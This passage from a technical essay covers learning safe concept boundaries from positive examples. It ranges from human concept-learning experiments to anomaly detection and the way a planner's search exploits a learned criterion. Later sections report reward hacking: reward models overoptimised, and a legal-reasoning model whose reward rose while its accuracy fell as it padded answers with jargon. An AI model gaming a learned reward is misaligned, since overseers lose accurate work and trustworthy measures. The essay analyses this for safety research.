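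Tenenbaum tested this model on eight people, who saw example numbers from a concept and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to it. When the only example was 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and almost nothing else. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit no simple mathematical rule, so people accepted nearby numbers, and their ratings fell below one half about two or three numbers beyond the examples. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in ratings. A version that used only the smallest fitting rule accounted for only 47%, because it generalized much less than people did when many rules fitted about equally well.

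Learning takes more examples when many possible rules have similar sizes. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum showed six people sets of 2 to 50 dots on a screen. Each dot stood for a healthy combination of cholesterol and insulin levels, and people had to guess the rectangle that the dots came from. Their rectangles extended well beyond the dots when there were few, and fit closely around them when there were 50.

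In one version of the model, if n dots span a range r in some direction, a point at distance d beyond them lies in the true rectangle with probability

1/(1 + d/r)^(n−1)

This falls to one half at a distance of r for two dots, 0.26r for four and 0.014r for fifty. The hundredfold penalty on false acceptances requires about 99% confidence, so a learner would go only 0.3% of the range beyond four dots and behave almost exactly like the closure rule.

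### If the examples aren't random draws

The size principle doesn't apply if the learner picks cases and a teacher labels them, because every rule that fits the labels makes them equally probable. Murphy works through the example of 16, 8, 2 and 64, where the candidate rules are the powers of two, the even numbers and all numbers, each limited to numbers below 100. With equal priors, each rule keeps a probability of one third, so the learner gives 88 a two-thirds chance of belonging and 87 a one-third chance. Further powers of two won't change these probabilities.

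A learner that wrongly assumes its examples are drawn uniformly at random becomes far too confident. Suppose the fridge is on in 99% of good kitchen states, and the learner has seen twenty good states, all with the fridge on. If it treats all good states as equally likely, "the fridge must be on" halves the size of the concept, so the examples favour that rule by 2^20, or about a million to one. The learner will then reject every good state in which the fridge is off. The correct ratio is 1/0.99^20, or about 1.2 to 1. In the example where a gamma-ray burst had contaminated all the food, the same mistake would make the learner nearly certain that burritos have to be radioactive.

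### Counting bits instead of variables

Nobody can list all the rules that people find plausible, but a simple bound applies to any language for describing rules. Suppose the true rule has a description of K bits and the learner picks a rule of that length that accepts all the good examples. There are at most 2^K rules of that length. Putting this number into the formula used for lists of forbidden combinations, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε for N rules, shows that this many good examples are enough:

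m = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε

With ε and δ at 0.05, a 100-bit rule needs about 1,400 good examples and a 1,000-bit rule needs about 14,000. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so a rule about a detailed state needs no more examples than an equally short rule about a simple state.

However, if the learner sees only good examples, the bound limits false rejections but not false acceptances, because the rule "accept everything" has a very short description and fits any set of good examples. If the learner also sees bad examples, the same formula limits the two kinds of error combined, but only for test cases from the same source as the examples.

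The size principle can supply some of the missing protection. Suppose the learner's prior halves with each extra bit of description. It then prefers the rule with the lowest value of

K + n log₂ s

An extra condition makes the description longer, but it also reduces s, which saves bits on every example. Suppose "contains no botulinum toxin" adds 30 bits. If half the cases the looser rule accepts contain the toxin, the condition saves one bit per example and offsets the added 30 bits after 30 good burritos. If only one case in a million does, it saves about 0.0000014 bits per example and takes about 21 million good burritos to offset them.

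A danger that makes up only a small part of what the looser rule accepts is therefore very hard to learn about this way, however deadly it is. The closure rule avoids this problem because it includes every available condition that all the examples satisfy. But it also includes conditions they satisfy only by accident, and if the language can express too many conditions, the rule accepts nothing new.

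### Dalmatians and other animals

Learning words is closer to learning about burritos, since people have to generalise from real objects. In Tenenbaum's experiments, people who saw three dalmatians labelled with a new word took it to mean dalmatians, while those who saw three dogs of different breeds took it to mean dogs in general. Three examples were enough because the candidate categories differ so much in size.

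Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, reanalysed Molly Lewis and Michael Frank's larger version of this experiment, with 520 adults. Participants picked everything that a new word could name from 24 pictures. Some pictures shared only a broad category with the examples, such as other kinds of animal. Participants chose 1.1% of these after three narrow examples and 77.5% after three varied ones.

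Vera used distances in eight trained image networks to check whether visual similarity could explain the difference. Distance predicted part of what people accepted. But a learner that accepted every picture within a fixed distance of the examples' average showed a gap of at most 67 percentage points between narrow and varied examples, compared with 76 for people. The shortfall is about one picture in twelve, which is fairly weak evidence against the similarity explanation.

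The size principle also doesn't fully fit these data. It predicts that people will be less willing to extend a word to other dogs after seeing three dalmatians than after seeing one. Lewis and Frank found this effect when the single-example trials came first. When the three-example trials came first, the effect disappeared, or reversed if the pictures appeared one after another.

### Language models

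Language models can learn a concept from examples in their prompt, without further training. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) tested this with an invented word, "bnik". Each prompt contained ten positive and ten negative examples. Each example described how many of the available apples (or other objects) a person had and stated whether that person had "bnik of" them. The model then had to judge a new case.

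The researchers measured a rule's complexity by the number of logical and arithmetical operations in its shortest description. "Less than 5" takes one operation, and "between 5 and 10" takes three. As the number of operations rose from one to five, the average accuracy of Qwen2-72B, the largest model they tested, fell from 90% to 74%, and that of Gemma-2-9B fell from 83% to 66%. Guessing would score 50%. Like people, these models learned simple rules more easily. However, the prompts included negative examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would choose a tight rule without them.

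*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models would infer a narrow concept from positive examples alone. For example, the numbers 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd and all end in 3. Only ten numbers up to 100 end in 3, compared with 50 that are odd, so the size principle favours the narrower rule by 5^4, or 625 to 1. People strongly preferred the narrower rule, but GPT-4o did not when it received only the examples and the question. When the prompt also listed properties of each number, such as "ends with 3", GPT-4o's answers became close to people's. The researchers looked for evidence that gaps in the models' knowledge of numbers caused the earlier failures and found none, so the models seem to have needed a reminder of which rules to compare.

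OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, made the opposite mistake. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that after one example it accepted little besides that number, whereas people also accepted similar numbers and numbers that fit possible rules. After four examples, it agreed with the Bayesian model about as closely as people did. Of the simplified models tested, the one that best described o1-mini used no prior and selected the rule that made the examples most probable. The designer of a tight boundary would want something close to this behaviour, but without the false rejections after one example.

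All these models are from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so their error rates are out of date. The tests still help distinguish a preference for simple rules from a preference for narrow ones, because a model can have one without the other.

### Why five pictures can be enough

Image networks can learn new categories quickly if earlier training has given them suitable features. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, took a network trained to recognise 1,000 categories and tested whether it could tell apart pairs drawn from 1,000 new ones, such as coatis and numbats.

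The network turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, which define a point in a high-dimensional space. The learner averages the coati points and the numbat points separately, then assigns a new picture to whichever average is closer. Its average accuracy was 92.0% with one picture of each animal and 98.6% with five. Accuracy was only about 50 to 65% when the learner used raw pixels or an untrained network.

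Sorscher and colleagues predict the error from a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is mainly the squared distance between the two categories' centres, relative to how spread out the tested category is. A correction makes errors more likely for whichever category is more spread out. The noise has two main parts:

- The averages of a few pictures miss the true centres. This noise shrinks with more examples, and also when a category's variation is spread over more directions.
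- Pictures within a category may vary along the line between the two centres. More examples don't remove this noise, because it affects the test picture itself.

If the categories are equally spread out and don't vary along that line, the ratio is

½ × S × √(D × m)

where S is the relative squared distance, D is the effective number of directions in which the category varies, and m is the number of examples of each category. Going from one example to five multiplies the ratio by 2.2, which would reduce an 8% error to about 0.1%. The measured average fell only to 1.4%, presumably because some pairs of categories are very similar or vary along the line between their centres.

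*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* also uses closely related formulas to predict the errors of five-example classifiers built from human brain activity, and *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) uses them to predict how well networks generalise to unseen rules about relations. The learner may not need pictures of the new categories. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes how the centres of visual categories line up with the positions of their names in models trained on text, so a name can stand in for the average picture.

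High dimensions make it easier to tell two concepts apart from few examples. Methods that cover the good cases with balls or convex hulls fail in high dimensions because they have to account for variation in every direction. But a learner choosing between coatis and numbats needs only the direction from the average coati to the average numbat, and when variation is spread over many directions, little of it falls along that one.

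But the learner can find this direction only because it has examples of both categories, and it doesn't draw a boundary around either, so it will still label a teapot "coati" or "numbat".

### Too many features

Anomaly detection is closer to the tight-boundary problem. A detector is trained only on normal cases, then flags anything sufficiently unlike them. Tenenbaum notes that detectors based on estimated probabilities also need negative examples to set the cutoff in a principled way, because the right cutoff can differ between concepts by many orders of magnitude. Designers can instead set the cutoff by deciding how many normal cases to reject.

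Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, show that a richer description of each case can make detection worse. In their model, each normal case has d independent attributes that follow bell curves, and an anomaly has an unusual value in just one. The detector flags cases that are improbable overall, meaning those with a large total distance from the average. For a fixed rate of false alarms, its advantage over guessing shrinks as 1/√d when attributes are added.

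More training examples wouldn't help, because the detector in this model already has the exact distribution of normal cases. Ordinary variation in all the other attributes still hides the unusual one. Setting a separate limit on each attribute avoids most of this problem. The table applies both methods to an anomaly six standard deviations from normal in one attribute, with each method set to reject 5% of normal cases.

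| Attributes | Anomalies caught by total distance | Anomalies caught by separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 73% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 93% |

The result from Reiss and colleagues is therefore a strong reason not to rely on total distance, but a weaker reason to avoid rich descriptions. Separate limits on each attribute still work only if the danger shows up clearly in at least one of them, and a trained network's features may not be arranged that way.

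Experiments suggest that anomaly detectors using features from trained networks often fail to learn a narrow concept from normal examples. The detectors compared each new image with its nearest normal examples. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal image, so guessing scores 50%. When all the normal photographs showed one person's face and the anomalies showed other people, the best detectors scored 100%. When the normal photographs shared a facial expression and the anomalies had different expressions, the best score was only 60%.

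The network's features contained information about expressions, since a simple classifier that used the same features but was also trained on anomalies scored 89%. Without anomalies, the detector's training data gave no indication that expression mattered more than identity or head angle.

Designers can also supply this information through their choice of training labels. In a harder test with several normal expressions and one anomalous one, the unguided detectors scored at most 55%. A detector whose network was trained on expression labels scored 71%, but one trained on identity labels scored only 55%. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the one in which the anomaly appears. This is hard to do for a danger nobody has thought of, because designers don't know which attribute to include.

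### Nearly perfect predictions, wrong boundaries

For plans, the boundary separates valid continuations from invalid ones. A model can predict valid steps almost perfectly and still get this boundary badly wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random can make an invalid move only when a column is full. Columns are rarely full, so the model makes a valid move in more than 99% of states.

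Their tests therefore look for continuations that should reveal a difference between two states. They also check whether a model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state.

One study trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on taxi journeys. The data included each route's start, destination and turns, but no map. Some networks were trained on shortest routes, some on routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and some on random walks. The researchers then tested the networks by forcing them to take random but valid detours.

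| Training routes | Score for treating equivalent histories alike (out of 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

All three networks predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time. But the map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

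A shortage of examples doesn't explain these failures well. Suppose the recordings had shown each intersection, and a learner allowed only the turns it had seen someone make there. With 4,580 intersections and eight compass directions, there are 36,640 possible turns, and the rule can be described with one bit for each. By the description-length bound, about 510,000 routes would be enough for the learner to reject at most 5% of new routes from the same source, and it would never accept a street that doesn't exist. The network trained on shortest routes saw 2.9 million routes. Its task was harder because it had to work out its location from the turns, but the comparison shows how much the choice of what to record can matter.

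The variety of the examples mattered too. People following shortest routes seldom show what to do after a wrong turn, while random walks cover many such situations. Similarly, a network trained on championship games of Othello did badly on the boundary tests and failed as soon as researchers forced unusual moves, whereas one trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly under the same conditions. This is a problem for learning a tight boundary over plans, because the most natural examples are plans that competent people carried out in ordinary circumstances.

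A model can represent the current state without reliably using it to decide which steps are valid. Vafa and colleagues could read the current intersection from the taxi networks' features more than 90% of the time, even in networks whose performance collapsed after a few detours. More recently, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on move sequences and recovered the board layout from their internal features with up to 99% accuracy. That result doesn't show that the models reliably use the layout to decide which moves are valid.

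Off-the-shelf language models had a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fully determined the answer, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on treating two sets of clues alike when they left the same arrangements possible. These results show that success on ordinary tasks is poor evidence of an accurate boundary. They don't show how current models would do, because GPT-4 is now several generations old and the taxi networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

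### What earlier training leaves out

Earlier training can make the description of a familiar concept much shorter. Suppose a network has a million features, and one of them corresponds to "safe burrito". Specifying that feature takes 20 bits, so the description-length bound is about 340 good examples with ε and δ of 0.05. If the concept is a fixed combination of three features, specifying it takes 60 bits, and the bound is about 890 examples. Describing the same concept in terms of atoms might take millions of bits.

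This works only if the features reflect the differences that matter. Training a network to name the objects in photographs doesn't encourage it to develop a feature for botulinum toxin, because a poisoned burrito has the same name and appearance as a safe one. If the two burritos produce identical features, more examples can't help, just as they couldn't with identical photographs. If the features differ only slightly, as with the facial expressions, even good examples may not show that the difference matters.

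Designers can test whether a network's features are good enough to detect a known danger by collecting some bad cases and seeing whether a simple classifier can use the features to separate them from good ones. When Reiss and colleagues did this for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the classifier scored 87% with one network's features, while a detector that had seen only normal photographs scored 59% with the same features. The test requires examples of the danger, so it can't show whether the features would also separate out dangers that nobody has listed.

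## Does the answer hold when a planner searches for accepted plans?

Most of the sample sizes so far stop applying once a planner searches for plans that the learned rule accepts. They are chosen to limit how often the rule is wrong on cases from the same source as the examples, but a planner generates its own cases. In the simplest calculation, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of plans the planner considers. The closure rule, which accepts a case only if every rule in the class that fits the examples accepts it, doesn't need extra examples, but its guarantee requires the true concept to be in that class.

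### How search multiplies a small error

Let a be the chance that a random candidate plan is bad and the rule accepts it. A planner that samples N independent candidates will find N × a such plans on average. If a is one in a million and N is a billion, that is an average of 1,000 bad plans.

To keep the chance of meeting any of them below 5%, a must be at most about 0.05/N, or 5 × 10^−11. With both good and bad examples, a rule with a 100-bit description needed about 1,400 examples for an error of 5%. The number of examples is inversely proportional to the error, so the same bound now gives about 1.4 trillion. Even testing a finished rule would take about 60 billion random candidates, with no false acceptances, to be 95% confident that the rate is this low.

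The chance that the planner chooses a bad plan depends on how it picks among the accepted ones. Suppose the billion candidates also include a million good plans that the rule accepts. If the planner picks an accepted plan at random, the chance that it's bad is 0.1%. If it picks the one with the highest score, the chance depends on how the bad plans score. They might score higher because they skip a slow safety step, for example. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, and bad plans score 1.6 standard deviations higher on average, the winner is about as likely to be bad as good, which is an example of edge instantiation.

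N also understates how strongly a planner searches when it improves its plans step by step. Such a planner may look at only a thousand candidates and still find one that random sampling would find once in a billion tries.

### Limiting how unnatural the choice can be

Designers can limit the search instead of learning a more accurate rule. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor imagines a system that prints burritos atom by atom. It learns a "natural" distribution b from example burritos, then prints burritos from another distribution f, perhaps because its machinery can't produce most natural ones. Taylor measures the danger in "bits of unnaturalness". If no burrito is more than 2^k times as likely under f as under b, then f has at most k bits.

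Let c(x) be the cost of burrito x, which can't be negative. The expected cost then rises by a factor of at most 2^k:

E_f[c] = Σ f(x) c(x) ≤ Σ 2^k b(x) c(x)

= 2^k E_b[c]

If one natural burrito in a billion is fatal, a system with 10 bits of unnaturalness makes a fatal one at most about once in a million. This bound holds without a definition of "fatal" because the inequality covers every possible cost function.

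The measure also applies to search. If a planner draws N plans from b and picks the one it ranks highest, its probability of choosing any given plan is at most N times that plan's natural probability, because the plan has only N chances to be drawn. Searching a billion natural plans therefore adds at most 30 bits.

Taylor's use of the largest ratio instead of an average matters because a system could meet a tight limit on the average and still make a disaster far more likely than it would naturally be. AI developers often limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of f(x)/b(x) over the system's own outputs. Suppose a system gives a 1% chance to a disaster whose natural probability is one in a trillion. That is 33 bits of unnaturalness, but the KL divergence can be as low as 0.3 bits.

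One of Taylor's objections is that many unnatural burritos are harmless, so a strict limit could leave the system unable to act. For example, a new oven might give every burrito forty harmless features, each of which appears independently in half of ordinary burritos. Its burritos would have 40 bits of unnaturalness even though nothing was wrong with them.

Repeated use is a bigger problem because the bits can add up. A sequence of thirty burritos with one bit each can have 30 bits in total, which allows a billionfold increase in expected cost. The sequence could also reveal what f is, and f itself might contain a dangerous message. Taylor suggests limiting how unnatural the process that chooses f can be, but doesn't work this out in detail.

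The last objection concerns butterfly effects. Making any burrito might slightly change the course of history, for better or worse, so its expected harm and expected benefit are enormous and equal. A single bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove the half of burritos with good effects. The inequality still holds, but a limit of twice an enormous harm gives no useful protection.

As a safeguard, a commenter proposed choosing burritos that take little information to describe, given some good recipes. Taylor replied that most of the information in a burrito comes from thermal disorder, so this would favour small, cold, crystalline burritos, which are themselves extreme instances.

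### When the natural examples are biased

The unnaturalness measure depends on the natural distribution, b, being a good guide. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* challenges this assumption. In Armstrong's example, a gamma-ray burst contaminated the training burritos, but the radiation has faded by the time the system starts cooking. Every burrito the system can make therefore has zero probability under b, which makes its unnaturalness infinite.

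Armstrong then supposes that the training burritos came in tin foil and that some of the foil got mixed into the food, so the system has learned that the amount of metal can vary. If the designers give it more options, it could fill a burrito with nanomachines that remove ordinary carbon atoms and so restore the expected share of carbon-14. This burrito is possible under b, while an ordinary one isn't, so giving the system a dangerous option has lowered its measured unnaturalness.

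Taylor objected that burritos full of nanomachines would still be very unnatural, since natural ones contain none. Armstrong agreed, but replied that b rules out every normal burrito and doesn't rule out those with nanomachines, and added that a better example might have helped.

The reply limits the damage. A system with a fixed limit of, say, 10 bits would refuse to make either kind of burrito, which is a false rejection. The danger arises if the system always makes the least unnatural burrito available, or if frustrated designers keep raising the limit until it makes a burrito.

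### Learning for the cases a planner proposes

If designers know roughly how far the planner's proposals differ from ordinary plans, they can ask how many examples would make the rule accurate on those proposals. Lee and colleagues analyse a version of this problem. Their learner receives good cases from the test distribution and unlabelled cases from a reference distribution. In the simplest version, no set of cases is more than 1/σ times as likely in the test distribution as in the reference distribution. More generally, for a known q of at least 1, they require

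test probability ≤ (1/σ) × (reference probability)^(1/q)

for every set of cases. Up to constants and logarithms, any class of finite VC dimension is then learnable from this many examples of each kind:

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

The learner looks for a rule that accepts nearly all the good examples and as few of the reference cases as possible, which is nearly the definition of a tight boundary. One rule may not be enough, because it may use its flexibility to exclude reference cases that the planner would never propose. The learner therefore drops the reference cases it has already excluded, finds another rule using those that remain, and repeats. In the end, it accepts only cases that all its rules accept.

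The result may not be a rule from the original class. Suppose a burrito can contain 0 to 4 grams of salt, and all the good examples contain between 1 and 3. The true rule might be "at least 1 gram", with a planner that proposes burritos with 0 to 3 grams. Or it might be "at most 3 grams", with a planner that proposes 1 to 4. The good examples look the same in both cases. Neither rule is accurate in both, but accepting only burritos with 1 to 3 grams is.

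Suppose the planner's proposals have at most k bits of unnaturalness, by Taylor's measure, relative to the reference distribution. Then σ = 2^−k and q = 1, and this bound grows as 2^(2k). This is an inference from an upper bound, so the number of examples needed may grow more slowly. Lee and colleagues list the best possible rate for q = 1 as an open problem. They can replace 1/ε² with 1/ε if the test distribution also gives every set of cases at least a fixed fraction of its reference probability, but the bound still grows as 1/σ². The extra condition fails if the reference sample contains anything the planner would never propose.

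The good examples also have to be plans of the kind the planner proposes, which is difficult in practice. Designers usually have good plans from people instead, and a planner that can generate any number of unlabelled proposals. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) covers this situation. Suppose the training examples include only good plans that the planner might propose, and every kind of good plan is at least r times as common among them as among the planner's good proposals. For a class of VC dimension d, the learner then needs about d/(rε) good examples, ignoring logarithms, and a nearly matching lower bound means it can't do much better in general.

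If r is 2^−k, the requirement grows as 2^k. The table compares the two rates, treating the bits as a measure of the mismatch in each setting.

| Bits of unnaturalness | Natural plans searched | Increase in good examples, Mansouri and Ben-David | Increase in good examples, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 million times | 1 trillion times |
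| 30 | about 1 billion | 1 billion times | 10^18 times |

Both results still allow an average error of ε on the planner's proposals. They also assume that the proposals come from a fixed distribution. If the planner learns the new rule and searches for plans that the rule accepts, its proposals change, and designers have to start again with a new sample.

Mansouri and Ben-David also study a looser setting, in which the training examples and test cases can come from different distributions but the same rule labels both. The combined number of good and unlabelled examples must grow at least as fast as (1 + 1/(2γ))^(n/2) for n measurements, where γ is a margin parameter. For forty measurements and a γ of 0.1, this is about 4 × 10^15, ignoring constants. So even for a class of finite VC dimension, the number of examples needed can again be exponential in the number of measurements if the training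 and test distributions differ.

Computation is a separate obstacle, because finding the tightest rule that fits the examples is often intractable when there are many measurements. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast method for rules made of several separate intervals of a single measurement.

### The closure rule and the missing variable

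If the true concept is in the class, search under the closure rule can make false rejections more common, but it can't find a bad plan that the learner accepts. One missing variable can break this guarantee. Suppose a burrito is good if each of 101 measurements is in the right range, and the learner records all of them except the amount of botulinum toxin. A poisoned burrito can then match a safe one on all 100 recorded measurements, so a learner that accepts the safe one also accepts the poisoned one.

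Suppose one ordinary burrito in a billion contains a toxin that the recorded measurements miss. The rule then wrongly accepts one burrito in a billion, so tests on ordinary burritos are unlikely to reveal the problem. But a planner looking for the cheapest burrito might choose spoiled beans that pass every recorded measurement, and then every burrito it makes could contain the toxin.

If the learner records the toxin, the bound for boxes rises from about 33,200 examples to 33,500, with ε and δ at 0.05. The extra examples are enough to exclude the toxin however hard the planner searches. A tight boundary can therefore exclude unlisted dangers, as hoped on Arbital, even if nobody realises that a variable is dangerous, but only if the learner records that variable.

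Measuring unnaturalness in bits can fail in the same way. If the planner poisons every burrito, and one natural burrito in a billion is poisoned, the true unnaturalness is at least 30 bits, but it could be measured as zero over the other 100 variables.

However, a system that only chooses among burritos that cooks have made keeps Taylor's guarantee, even for variables nobody has recorded. If it picks the one it rates highest out of 1,000, any given burrito, including a poisonous one, is at most 1,000 times as likely as before, so the chance of poison is at most one in a million. But the system can never make anything that the cooks wouldn't.

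### Experiments on optimising a learned score

Developers already optimise language models against learned criteria. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that true quality at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then stalls or falls.

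Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

In this model, each answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, so at best the learner can pick the highest-quality answer among those 2M. The best of 2M draws exceeds the average by about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations, so squaring the number of comparisons raises the possible improvement by only about 41%.

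Picking the best of N answers produces a KL divergence of roughly ln N. By their bounds, if a search covers a thousand times as many answers, making full use of it takes between a thousand and a million times as many comparisons. These two rates match those in the table, although the derivation is quite different.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This is stronger evidence than the theory alone, since trained reward models do generalise from one answer to another. But the experiments measured average quality, and a tight boundary has to exclude rare disasters.

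Whether search makes results worse depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. A model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two have a 49% chance each, and the better of these gets the higher reward. The third is a poor answer with a 2% chance, but it gets the highest reward of all. The reward looks informative on ordinary outputs, yet strong optimisation selects the poor answer. By Taylor's measure, this takes fewer than six bits.

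*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports how quickly this can happen in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run on legal reasoning, a model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

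Designers can respond by collecting new labels for the optimised system's new outputs. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new human feedback slows the divergence between predicted and true reward, but each round helps less than the last.

### Lower bounds for large state spaces

Two recent papers argue that an optimiser needs an impractical amount of information about what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises an imperfect reward function. In their simplest case, each outcome is attainable with probability p, and a random attainable outcome is safe with probability s. If the agent is to reach a safe outcome with probability v, the designers must supply at least this many bits:

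(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

If one outcome in a million is safe and v is 99%, the part in square brackets is about 20 bits, roughly enough to identify one safe outcome. But that outcome may be impossible in the agent's environment, so the designers need a long list of alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the total is about 20 billion bits, which would take more than 600 years to supply at one bit a second.

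This calculation assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, as with the learner that considered every possible concept. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into known groups, where the learner generalises perfectly within a group and not at all between groups. They argue that this is unlikely to help enough, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But "no botulinum toxin" applies to every group, and so does any box or list of forbidden pairs. The theorem doesn't cover rules like these, and the paper leaves other kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem also concerns objectives that depend only on outcomes, whereas a boundary over plans depends on the actions too.

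Their other main result, which is more encouraging, is that under a mild condition, even very little information is enough for some reward function to lead to better results than an uninformed agent would get, provided that it is optimised only weakly. Like Taylor's inequality, this is a reason to limit the search rather than try to perfect the criterion.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems must reach similar expectations about a set of objectives. For one broad class of conversations, the number of bits they must exchange grows, in the worst case, in proportion to D × ν, where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. With forty yes-or-no variables, D is about a trillion. If the people and AI systems start with the same beliefs,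 ν is zero and this term disappears, so the result is mainly a reason to avoid starting from very different beliefs.

In another of Nayebi's results, agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover that their beliefs differ, if they differ only by ν. Nayebi makes the required number of samples grow exponentially with the number of states by letting ν shrink exponentially, as it might for a very rare hazard. The result therefore shows that rare hazards are hard to find by random sampling, but not that every large state space contains hazards this rare.

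Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the parts of the state space where mistakes are most dangerous. Suppose one in a million of the planner's proposals contains botulinum toxin. Designers would have to check about 3 million random proposals for a 95% chance of seeing one. To narrow the search, they have to already suspect a source of the toxin, such as old tinned beans. If one in a hundred proposals that use old tinned beans contains the toxin, checking 300 of those gives the same chance.
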